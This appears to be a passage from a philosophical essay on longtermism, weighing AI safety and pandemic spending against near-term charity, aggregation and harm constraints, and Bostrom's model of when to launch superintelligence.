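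Alexander accepts that the two ways of counting can disagree. He imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only present people would be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. But he thinks such choices almost never come up, since nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain.

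His more realistic test compares two ways to spend money. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse saves about 7,000 lives in expectation, and saving 7,000 people through GiveWell's charities costs about $30 million. He thinks $30 million spent on existential risk could probably buy a much better chance than one in a million. If so, a donor should fund that work even without counting future people.

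Whether it could is much less clear than he suggests. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the first $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would avert 1% of the risk. The table applies that assumption to the 8.2 billion people alive now, using three estimates of the risk this century. The last column assumes that later spending is a tenth as effective per dollar.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Cost per present life, first $1 billion | Cost per present life, later money |
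|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| 1% | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| 10% | $120 | $1,200 |

If the risk from AI is 0.1%, charities that save a life for $5,000 are a better use of money than even the first billion dollars spent on AI safety. At 1%, AI safety work is the better choice until its returns have fallen by a factor of about four, and at 10%, until they have fallen by a factor of about 40.

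Falls of that size are plausible because early money can go to the most promising researchers and projects, leaving later donors to fund what earlier ones passed over. If the world ends up spending tens of billions of dollars on these risks, the relevant question for the fund is what the last $100 million would achieve. A longtermist who expects 10^14 future lives would keep funding this work long after a donor who counts only present people had switched to bed nets.

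Pandemic spending does worse on this test. If a $250 billion programme removed 1% of the 3% risk that Ord estimates for this century, it would cost about $100,000 for each present person saved. That figure leaves out the smaller pandemics that the programme would also help to prevent, which count just as fully on the person-affecting view.

All these century-long figures also somewhat overstate the benefit of prevention to people alive now. If extinction came in 2095, most of them would already have died of something else, so preventing it would save few of them. A donor who counts only present people should therefore care much more about dangers in the next decade or two than in later ones. The case for AI safety then depends heavily on when dangerous systems are likely to arrive, as well as on how dangerous they would be.

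In a comment on Alexander's post, William MacAskill replied that any agreement between longtermists and people focused on the near term is "very fragile" and could end as more money goes into reducing existential risk or as the evidence changes. He also worried that people recruited without any concern for the future might decide that AI's benefits to themselves were worth the risk and try to speed up its development. The figures above support his first point, because counting only present people can justify a great deal of work on existential risk, but how much depends on estimates that differ a hundredfold.

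### Jones's estimate for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to work out the right amount of spending directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that people will develop AI, a question he had examined in an earlier model. People in the new model divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or does not. They should go on buying safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption, which gives

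*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

In this formula, *s* is the share of income spent on safety and *δ* is the risk of extinction. The elasticity *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or around 180 times yearly consumption per person. With a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, Jones gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

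The full model produces much larger numbers. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that people should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. If they also care about as many future people as are alive now, they should spend 29.5%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. When only present people counted, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

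These results are open to doubt. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. In the March 2025 version of the model, Jones appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to count only one of the ten years of spending as a cost. If all ten years count, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

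Even with the cost corrected, some spending on AI safety would still be worthwhile if the risk were 5%, the lower of two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. It would also be worthwhile if spending reduced the risk by more than he assumes. In his baseline case, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would take roughly $10 trillion, about 25 times what Shulman and Thornley allow for the same reduction in the risk of global catastrophe. Neither figure is based on evidence of what such spending has achieved, and the difference between them is large enough to reverse the conclusion.

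In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) raise a different problem with relying on people's willingness to pay. A person who thinks humanity may soon go extinct has less reason to save for later. If the chance of extinction each year is *M*, a benefit a year away counts for only 1 − *M* times as much. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but not if everybody dies. So the more people believe in the danger, the less they may want to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people expect to work, because those make the future more secure and so more worth investing in. The problem is most serious when people accept that the danger is real but doubt that anyone can reduce it.

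### Why not use the longtermist argument as well?

If future generations count, the case for the $400 billion programme is much stronger. Shulman and Thornley still want to keep the longtermist argument out of most government decisions because it "overshoots". It supports their programme, but also sacrifices that hardly anyone would accept, in return for even tiny cuts in risk.

A government that acted on the longtermist argument could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on any technology that carried even a very small risk. It could build colonies deep underground and keep their residents permanently isolated, ready to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for all this. Shulman and Thornley call this democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and sustain it. They also see moral objections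 to imposing such a policy on citizens who reject it.

Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so they rarely have to give up much more than they gain. American agencies already have to use it for major regulations. Its main drawback, for anyone who counts all present people equally, is that the basic calculation includes only the 181,500 Americans among the 5 million people the programme might save. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for counting foreigners too. They add that countries could share the cost of measures too expensive for one alone.

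Some measures would still fail the test. A refuge might save only a few thousand people in a catastrophe, which makes it a very expensive way to protect the present generation, but those survivors could keep the catastrophe from ending in human extinction. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more.

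Shulman and Thornley claim that such a policy would lower existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that, if it does, it permanently destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first probability and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would lower it by only another quarter of a point.

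Longtermists may not find this reassuring. A quarter of a percentage point is small compared with the original risk, but with 10^14 future lives at stake, it amounts to an expected loss of 250 billion lives. The policy could remove most of the risk that governments can remove and still leave work that longtermists consider more valuable than anything else a government does. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain.

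They ask longtermists to accept the limit anyway, and not to lobby privately for more once governments have funded everything that passes the test. One reason is respect for what other citizens want. The other is that people may reasonably fear what longtermists would do with political power, and if that fear keeps longtermists out of politics altogether, governments may not adopt even the measures that would benefit everyone alive now.

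## May present people be left to die, or be harmed, for the sake of people who may never exist?

Philosophers separate the question of which outcome is better from the question of what people ought to do. A surgeon who killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save five others would leave more people alive, but almost everyone thinks the killing would be wrong. Similarly, even if spending the $100 million fund on lowering the risk of extinction would do more good, in expected value, than spending it on bed nets, that choice might not be morally required, or even permissible.

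Greaves and MacAskill use the stakes-sensitivity argument to try to get from what would be best to what a person ought to do. They claim that when a great deal of value is at stake, a person ought to choose an option close to the best one, provided that it breaks no serious side constraint and overrides only comparatively minor personal prerogatives. A side constraint is a rule against treating people in certain ways even for a good result, and a personal prerogative is a person's freedom to favour their own life, family and projects. Greaves and MacAskill claim that decisions about where to give money or which career to take up meet these conditions.

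The idea that high stakes can override moral rules and personal freedoms is familiar. Kant held that lying is wrong even to save a friend's life, and critics have objected ever since that he ignored the stakes. In wartime, people plausibly lose the freedom to buy luxuries, to live with their families and even to avoid serious danger. Greaves and MacAskill need only a moderate version of this idea, which could still ban torture absolutely and always let parents save their own child.

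The 20,000 people who would die of malaria have claims to be rescued by the fund too, and most objections to the argument start from those claims. Such a claim is neither a side constraint nor a prerogative of the trustees, and neither of those seems to protect the patients. The trustees break no obvious rule by declining to buy nets, and they give up nothing of their own.

### Letting die and doing harm

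Most people think the moral reason against harming someone is stronger than the reason against allowing the same harm. A fund that works on pandemics instead of malaria lets people die but doesn't kill them. That makes its choice easier to defend, but letting someone die can still be wrong, as when a person walks past a drowning child.

The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it has awkward implications over long periods. Someone who drives to a shop holds up other drivers by a few seconds, which slightly changes when some of them conceive their children, and so which children they have. Over the centuries, those people and their descendants will cause some deaths and prevent others. If the deaths the drive leads to count for more than the deaths it prevents, because the driver helped to cause them, the driver should have stayed at home. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill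 and Mogensen (2019) conclude that the ordinary constraint against harm implies that people should do as little as possible. They think the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good with a focus on the long term.

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) proposes a less drastic answer, that doing harm is worse than allowing it only when the behaviour raises someone's *ex ante* risk, the risk judged beforehand on the information available. The drive to the shop may lead to deaths centuries later, but it is just as likely to prevent them, so it raises nobody's risk and the driver may go. A laboratory that creates a lethal pathogen does raise the risk to its neighbours, and perhaps to everyone.

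Unruh's proposal helps sort the losses that reducing existential risk can cause. A donor who funds pandemic research instead of bed nets leaves malaria patients with the risk they already had. A government that seizes a factory or detains a scientist makes the owner or the scientist worse off, so it needs a much stronger justification. Delaying a cure is hard to classify, so it is unclear whether a pause in AI would harm patients or only fail to help them. The constraint also counts against people who create existential risks. A government that stops the laboratory from making its pathogen is preventing it from imposing a risk on others, so the laboratory has a weak complaint.

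### A child against a billion small risks

Some philosophers deny that the larger expected number of lives should decide the matter, even when the choice is only about whom to save. For example, a donor might have to choose between paying to treat a child who will certainly die without treatment and paying for a measure that lowers the risk of death by one in a hundred million for each of a billion people. The treatment would save one life, and the measure would save ten in expectation.

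Someone who simply adds up benefits will fund the measure. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) gives a case in which adding up seems wrong. A driverless train is about to run over an unconscious man, and a bystander can stop it by pulling a lever that will make all the passengers late. She should pull it however many passengers there are. One explanation is that no single passenger suffers the combined delay, whereas the man suffers the whole of his death. Another is that weighing his life against lateness at all would be disrespectful.

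It seems right to save ten people from paralysis instead of one person from death, so it is hard to accept that claims never add up. Many philosophers therefore accept partial aggregation, on which weaker claims can add up against a stronger one only if they are strong enough to be relevant to it. Curran adapts a test of relevance from Alex Voorhoeve. A person's claim to avoid a smaller harm is relevant only if that person would be permitted to avoid it rather than spare someone else the larger harm. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches never add up against a death.

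Risks can also fail this test. Curran imagines a man who sees a child choking on the other side of a road. A car might hit the man if he crosses, but Curran thinks he would be wrong not to. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying in a 500-mile drive at about one in a million, so the risk that each of the billion people would avoid is about the same as that of driving five miles. Someone who refused to drive five miles to save a child's life because driving is dangerous would be acting very badly. If none of the billion may refuse to take that risk for the child, none of their claims is relevant, and the donor should pay for the treatment.

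### Judging by prospects or by deaths

The billion people could reply that this comparison leaves out the deaths. If each of them faces a separate danger, such as a rare reaction to a common food additive, then about ten of them will die because the donor treated the child. The chance that the measure would have saved nobody is about one in 22,000. Nobody knows who the ten are, but their deaths are as real as the child's would have been. If we judge the choice *ex post*, by who ends up dying, the donor is choosing between ten deaths and one, and partial aggregation allows those deaths to be added up.

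Curran accepts this for separate dangers but argues that existential risks are different, because they tend to strike everyone or no one. Suppose the measure instead removes a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that a single disaster kills all billion people. It still saves ten lives in expectation, but there is no outcome in which ten people die. If the donor treats the child, almost certainly nobody else will die as a result. Curran therefore discounts each of the billion possible deaths by how unlikely the measure is to prevent it. That leaves a billion very weak claims, so on her view the child should again get the treatment. Her own example weighs ten patients against AI security research that would save 50 people in expectation from a country of 100 million.

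The order of the steps matters. Someone could first ask whether the possible deaths are comparable with the child's death, which they obviously are, and only then discount them for their improbability. The total would be ten lives, and the donor would fund the measure. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path that would shorten a great many journeys but pass over an island with one inhabitant, whom a falling plane has a tiny chance of killing. If we judge relevance before discounting, no amount of saved time could justify that risk, because delays are irrelevant to a death, but hardly anyone lives by such a rule.

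An example from the philosopher Johann Frick, which Heikkinen (2022) uses in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, also gives a direct reason to judge by prospects. A million children will die unless all of them receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine A fails in 1% of cases at random, so 10,000 unknown children will die. Vaccine B always works against the disease but kills the carriers of a certain gene, and doctors already know which 10,000 children carry it. The number of deaths is the same, yet most people would choose A, which gives every child a 99% chance of living. An *ex post* view that looks only at the deaths cannot explain this preference.

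However, strict priority for the strongest individual prospect is also hard to believe, because it would mean leaving any number of unidentified people to die to save one identified person. Heikkinen notes that Frick avoids this by treating individual claims as only part of what makes an act right or wrong, so a big enough difference in expected value can outweigh them. Heikkinen therefore has to assume that the longtermist option in his own example is better, but not overwhelmingly so. In that example, a donor with $1 million must choose between cash transfers to about a thousand very poor households and AI research that has a tiny chance of helping vast numbers of people later.

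Longtermists will say that the difference in expected lives saved is usually overwhelming. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, $100 million spent on AI safety saves 5,000 times as many lives in expectation as the same amount spent on bed nets, and it is not obvious that individual claims should outweigh that. If extinction risk stays at 20% a century, as in one of Thorstad's examples, the ratio falls to about two, and a moderate priority for people whose need is certain would be enough to favour a dying child. The argument from individual claims is therefore strongest where the longtermist's estimated advantage is already small.

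### The same argument applied to extinction

Greaves and MacAskill reply that limits on aggregation would rule out too many obligations. A single British soldier who fought in the Second World War brought only a tiny benefit to any particular person, and the same is true of someone who votes, joins an important protest or cuts their carbon emissions. Yet people are sometimes obliged to do these things, and the natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall.

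Heikkinen answers that under partial aggregation, small benefits still have value but become irrelevant when they compete with something much more serious. For example, a citizen may have a duty to vote, but not if someone will die unless the citizen stays to help. Greaves and MacAskill concede something close to this in a footnote, where they say that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

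Heikkinen also argues that we are most easily persuaded by high stakes when the individuals affected have strong claims. We lie to a murderer to save ten lives because each of the ten would lose far more by dying than the murderer does by hearing a lie. Letting one person die so that nobody ever breaks a fingernail would be different, even if it prevented an astronomical number of broken nails.

He thinks the lives that extinction would prevent are more like the fingernails than they first appear. Coming into existence may benefit a person, but he finds it plausible that escaping extreme poverty would benefit them more. Prioritizing humanity's survival would then be like a foundation spending centuries treating minor ailments while someone dies today whose treatment it could have bought. Many people will find the comparison strained, since a whole good life is not much like a cured ailment.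 But denying that existence is a benefit at all would not help the longtermist, because possible people would then have no claim to be created.

Another reply is that extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and each of them has as strong a claim against death as the child. Even people who think humanity's absence would be no further loss can accept this. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) defends the view that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On that view, a catastrophe that killed everyone would still be the worst possible by number of victims.

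Whether this helps depends on how much a measure lowers each person's risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI, $100 million lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. For each living person, that is about as much safety as they would gain by avoiding one 500-mile drive, which is too little to count against a child's certain death. If the risk from AI is instead 10%, and the money removes the same share of it, each person's risk falls by one in 10,000, equal to 50,000 miles of driving. It is less clear that everyone would have to accept that much danger for a stranger.

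Bed nets don't rescue children who are certain to die, either. If nets for 1,000 children prevent one death, each child's risk falls by one in 1,000. This is a thousand times each person's benefit under the cautious AI estimate, but only ten times the benefit under the higher one. A donor who judges by prospects should therefore feel less torn about nets than about a named hospital patient, and may reasonably think that claims only ten times weaker can be added together and weighed against the children's. Curran says her argument covers large risks as well as certainties, but that doesn't mean it covers every health programme that saves lives.

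It also matters whether grants are judged individually or together. Removing a 10% risk of extinction would raise each living person's chance of survival by ten percentage points, which is clearly a larger benefit than being spared a headache. But if the same work were split into thousands of grants, the benefit of each grant to each person could be too small to count. A view on which each grant is wrong but all of them together are required needs an account of when to judge them together.

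Curran doesn't claim that everybody should side with the patient. She notes that, by similar reasoning, many existing efforts against natural disasters would probably be wrong, which some readers will take as a reason to reject limits on aggregation. She finds it plausible both that the bystander must stop the train and that people may work against catastrophic risks, but suspects that no moral theory can consistently allow both. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue for full aggregation instead of accommodating its critics, because longtermism would lose its main cause if it gave up work on extinction.

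### What if the future people have no claim at all?

Curran deliberately gives future people the same kind of claims as present people. Many who reject longtermism would not, because present choices determine which future people exist. If a government's policy leads to one set of people living in 2200 instead of another, the people who exist then cannot say that a different policy would have been better for them, so long as their lives are worth living. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

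Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of climate change. Most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet alive, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If that removed the duty to help them, governments would have far less reason to limit emissions than nearly everyone believes. The example, like their reply about a permanent authoritarian government, supports caring about how later generations live but gives much less reason to make sure they exist.

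Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues on deontological grounds, meaning from duties and rights, that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons" and therefore at least some rights. Such a right could forbid burying leaking nuclear waste under a place where people will live in a thousand years. It is much harder to see how anyone could have a right to be created, because if that right were violated, its holder would never exist.

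### How much can the future ask?

A duty to help people in extreme poverty is already demanding, because a well-off person could almost always save another life. Philosophers usually ask how much rich people must give up for the very poor, but Mogensen has argued, in separate work on moral demands, that the far future changes this problem. On a utilitarian view that counts future people equally, duties to the poor also seem to give way, because the money would do more good if spent on improving the far future.

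The demands could also last much longer. Donors might one day run out of children whom $5,000 would save, but a longtermist would still think small reductions in risk were worth paying for. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, giving $100 to AI safety adds an expected 100 lives, so the $2,000 spent on a holiday could have added an expected 2,000. If that figure is even roughly right, it is hard to say which holidays are permissible.

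Greaves and MacAskill offer no new account of where the demands should stop. They say only that, even if there is a fixed limit to the total sacrifice morality can require, present-day society and most individuals in rich countries are nowhere near it. That is probably true of people who give nothing, but it doesn't establish where the limit is, so a society that accepted the argument would not know when it had given enough.

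A limit on sacrifice also protects donors rather than the people who would lose aid. It restricts how much a donor must give but doesn't determine where the money should go. A foundation that moves its whole budget from malaria to AI safety sacrifices nothing, because it was going to spend the money anyway. The families who would have received bed nets go without them, though they are among the poorest people in the world and nobody has consulted them.

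### Neglect that builds up

In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, the philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer worries that if many donors always put the far future first, they will systematically neglect the people in greatest need today, especially in low-income countries. She calls this the Far-Future Priority Objection. She uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimates that assume 10^24 future lives. On their lowest estimate, only work on AI risk clearly beats bednets, so the neglect would be less automatic than she suggests, though it could still be severe.

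Longtermists typically say that their projects do no serious harm in the near term. Hupfer responds with the example of a law that doesn't mention a minority but gradually diverts resources from it to a better-off group nearby. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and she thinks it reasonable to say that the law has seriously harmed it, even though no single decision did.

The analogy works better for governments than for private donors. A state owes its citizens fair treatment and takes taxes from them, so it can wrong a minority by repeatedly passing it over. A donor in Norway who has never supported malaria programmes has taken nothing from a village in Malawi. A foundation that has supplied the village's bed nets for ten years, and whose nets the local health service has come to plan around, is more open to the charge of wronging the villagers if it leaves without warning.

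Hupfer argues that longtermists face a dilemma if the neglect is a harm. If they hold that causing serious harm is always wrong, then repeatedly favouring the future is wrong and longtermism fails. If they hold that high enough stakes can justify serious harm, then the harm will always be justified, because tens of trillions of lives are at stake. She concludes that they must either accept the neglect or find a new principle that sometimes gives present people priority, and she rejects several candidates for such a principle.

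Limits on aggregation could give longtermists a principle for making exceptions, but the exceptions would be more frequent than they want. If the limits apply at all, they favour people with strong claims in a great many small funding decisions. A rule that a tenth of all giving must go to people alive now would prevent total neglect, but its defenders would have to explain why the share should be a tenth rather than a fifth. Donors might also split their money because they are unsure which moral view is correct, a justification that does not depend on finding an exception within longtermism.

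Some people alive today are owed help even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. A company that has poisoned a village's water owes the village clean water and compensation. It can't settle that debt by paying for pandemic research, even if the research would save more lives. A blog post, *What We Owe the Future* (2026), warns that talk of duties to future generations can be used to excuse delaying justice for the disproportionately poor communities already harmed by extraction and pollution.

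Claims of repair are narrower than a general claim to help, because they bind only those who did the damage or hold the proceeds. They don't show that a donor with no part in the damage must buy bed nets. They may also have exceptions. If a company could prevent a nuclear war by paying its debt a year late, it should pay late. But a debtor who cited a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity every time the payment fell due would be refusing to pay.

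### Killing people to lower the risk

The discussion so far has mostly concerned failing to help people. Suppose instead that terrorists hidden in a city of a million people are about to release a pathogen that might kill everyone on Earth. A government can't find them in time, but it can destroy the city. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive now, destroying the city means fewer expected lives lost when the chance of extinction is above about one in 8,200. If we also count 10^14 future lives, a chance of about one in a hundred million is enough.

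This kind of reasoning worries the philosopher Peter Singer, a utilitarian whose work inspired much of effective altruism, and Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics. Both have warned that making humanity's long-term survival the overriding goal could justify atrocities. Singer has pointed to the crimes that Lenin and Stalin excused with the promise of communism. He doesn't accuse today's longtermists of wanting anything similar, but he observes that Marx didn't foresee what governments would do in his name either.

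Greaves and MacAskill use the French Revolution to discuss the objection. They argue that even if the Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run, that would not justify the guillotine. One reason is that the constraints against such acts are much closer to absolute than ordinary constraints, so a better expected outcome isn't enough to override them. The other is that in almost every case some other option would achieve a similar long-term good without the atrocity, as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

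The first reason depends on the word "closer". If killing innocent people is permitted once enough lives are at stake, 10^14 lives will often be enough, even after multiplication by a small probability. If it is never permitted, the government must not destroy the city even when everyone, including the city's inhabitants, would otherwise certainly die.

Comparing what each person stands to gain or lose gives a more believable answer. If the chance of extinction is 1%, destroying the city raises each inhabitant's risk of death from 1% to 100% and lowers everyone else's from 1% to zero. Each inhabitant's loss equals each other person's gain only when the chance of extinction reaches 50%. The number of people who might live in the future makes no difference. A theory that allows some adding up of gains across people would set the threshold lower, and the constraint against doing harm would raise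 it again.

A longtermist who adopts this answer has to explain why the same comparison doesn't also favour the child who needs treatment. The best explanation is that harming differs from failing to save, so people may add up benefits when deciding whom to help but not when deciding whom to kill. This position is coherent, and many people probably hold something like it. But a longtermist who wants a firm ban on atrocities then needs more than a count of lives, and has to show that the distinction holds up against the problem of unforeseeable consequences that Unruh tries to solve.

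Greaves and MacAskill's point about alternatives is more useful in cases of oppression than in the case of the doomed city. A government worried about engineered pathogens could imprison every biologist able to make one. It could instead license laboratories, inspect them and screen orders for dangerous DNA. It could even pay the scientists to do other work, which would be expensive but would leave them free. When officials claim that only repression will work, they should have to show that they have tried the alternatives.

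Moral uncertainty gives a further reason to hold back. An official who is 80% sure that the number of future lives at stake justifies a massacre should consider the 20% chance of committing one of the worst possible wrongs. But this will restrain only people who think some wrongs are too serious to risk for any number of lives. Someone who weighs the two possibilities by the number of lives each involves would still favor the massacre, because so many more lives are at stake in the future.

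Given the historical record, such an official should be less sure of the numbers. Regimes that killed for the sake of a glorious future never delivered it. Those who made the calculations also tended to gain power from them, which is a reason to distrust the results. Even someone who cares only about outcomes can therefore support a firm rule against atrocities, on the ground that people who think they have found an exception are nearly always wrong. The rule would be mistaken in a real case like the doomed city, but a government that allowed exceptions would probably see many false cases for every real one.

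Defenders of longtermism complain that critics make it sound more bloodthirsty than it is. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that Torres quotes a sentence by Bostrom without its opening words, "for standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what one theory implies, and he isn't a consequentialist (someone who judges acts only by their results). The objection is fair as a defense of Bostrom, but it is only partly reassuring about longtermism's influence, because a politician looking for a reason to detain people could leave out the same words.

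## When would delaying advanced AI save more present lives than it costs?

Delaying superintelligence would give researchers more time to make it safe, but people would keep dying of diseases that it could have cured. Delay would both help and harm people alive today, so the trade-off arises even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

Each year 63 million people die, about 0.8% of those now alive. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, delaying it by a year saves more present lives than it loses if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented only half of the deaths, the threshold is roughly 0.4 points.

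Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, because anyone who survives a successful launch (full-scale deployment of the system) might live for centuries. He uses the narrow person-affecting view, which he doesn't claim is correct but thinks may be part of a more plausible view.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If it is launched, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

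If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. At a risk of 95%, for example, each person has a one-in-20 chance of 1,400 years, or 70 expected years. That beats 40, although the most likely result by far is that everybody dies immediately.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would be 67%.

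Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because the patient can't escape danger by refusing surgery, as someone can by refusing to play. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

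His *x* is the chance of extinction, which may be lower than the chance that people lose control of the system. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave many people alive, so he thinks the acceptable chance of building one could be higher than 97%.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a rate *m* of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, until the launch, and at a rate *n* of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Safety research lowers the risk that the launch kills everyone. If the risk starts at *x*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years it is

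*x* = *x*₀ × e^(−*kt*), where *k* = −ln(1 − *g*).

A person's expected years of life are then

(1 − e^(−*mt*)) / *m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *x*) / *n*.

The first term is how long they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success at a rate of *k* × *x* a year. Meanwhile people die at the rate *m*, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − *x* of the long life. The loss is slightly smaller than that, because the year spent waiting is itself a year of life, worth *n*, or 1/1,400 of the prize. So it is worth waiting as long as

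*k* × *x* > *m* × (1 − *x*) − *n*.

The two sides are equal when the risk has fallen to (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *k*), and that is the time to launch.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *k* about 0.105. At first, waiting gains 5.3 percentage points a year and loses only 1.2. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, while the loss grows because each person who dies would have had a better chance of surviving the launch. They meet at a risk of 18.6%, after 9.4 years, which is also the figure in Bostrom's table. The formula gives these results for other waits:

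| Wait | Risk at launch | Present people alive at launch | Present people expected to survive it | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 64% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 57% | 813 |
| 30 years | 2% | 47% | 46% | 668 |

In this case, a delay of 9.4 years saves more present lives than it loses. About a fifth of the population dies during the delay, but the expected number who survive the launch rises from 4.1 billion to 5.3 billion. Launching at once loses 210 expected years per person, compared with 97 for waiting ten years too long.

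The 2.5% death rate overstates how many present people would die during a delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over a life expectancy of 40 years, but most deaths occur in old age and most people are not old. The actual rate is about 0.8%, so about 7% of present people would die in the first nine years, rather than 21%. Their death rate would rise as they aged. If it averaged 1% over the wait, the formula would put the best launch date about 17 years away, when the risk would be 8%.

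A smaller medical benefit has a similar effect. If a successful launch would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best wait in the same example is almost 20 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%.

Bostrom calculates the wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, all with the 2.5% death rate and the 1,400-year lives:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
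|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The best wait is short if researchers reduce the risk very quickly, because they soon finish, and it can also be short if they reduce it very slowly, because waiting achieves so little. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk, and the deaths during that year outweigh this benefit by more than two to one. The wait is longest when the risk is high and researchers can reduce it only gradually. If they can't reduce it at all, the choice in the model is again whether to launch at all, and never launching is better only if the risk is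 above 97%.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

So far a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one now. To allow for impatience, Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97% to about 44%. Discounting has a much smaller effect in the timing example, where it lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

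Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the best wait in the example falls to 6.7 years. If it is ten times as good, the best wait is 4.1 years. Further improvement shortens it only slightly, to about three and a half years even if life becomes infinitely good. Some delay is still worthwhile because a better life after the launch makes surviving the launch more important, and waiting can make the launch safer.

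A higher discount rate lengthens the optimal wait when life after the launch is no better than life now, because impatient people care less about the extra centuries. It can shorten the wait when life after the launch is twice as good, because they want the improvement soon. In that case, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Bostrom also allows for caution, since few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan if they won. He uses a measure of caution from health economics, with a middle value of 0.26, which makes each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before. This is fairly mild caution, as someone with that attitude would still accept the coin toss if winning multiplied the value of their remaining life by about 2.6. Including it lengthens the wait in the example from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the launch then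 has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

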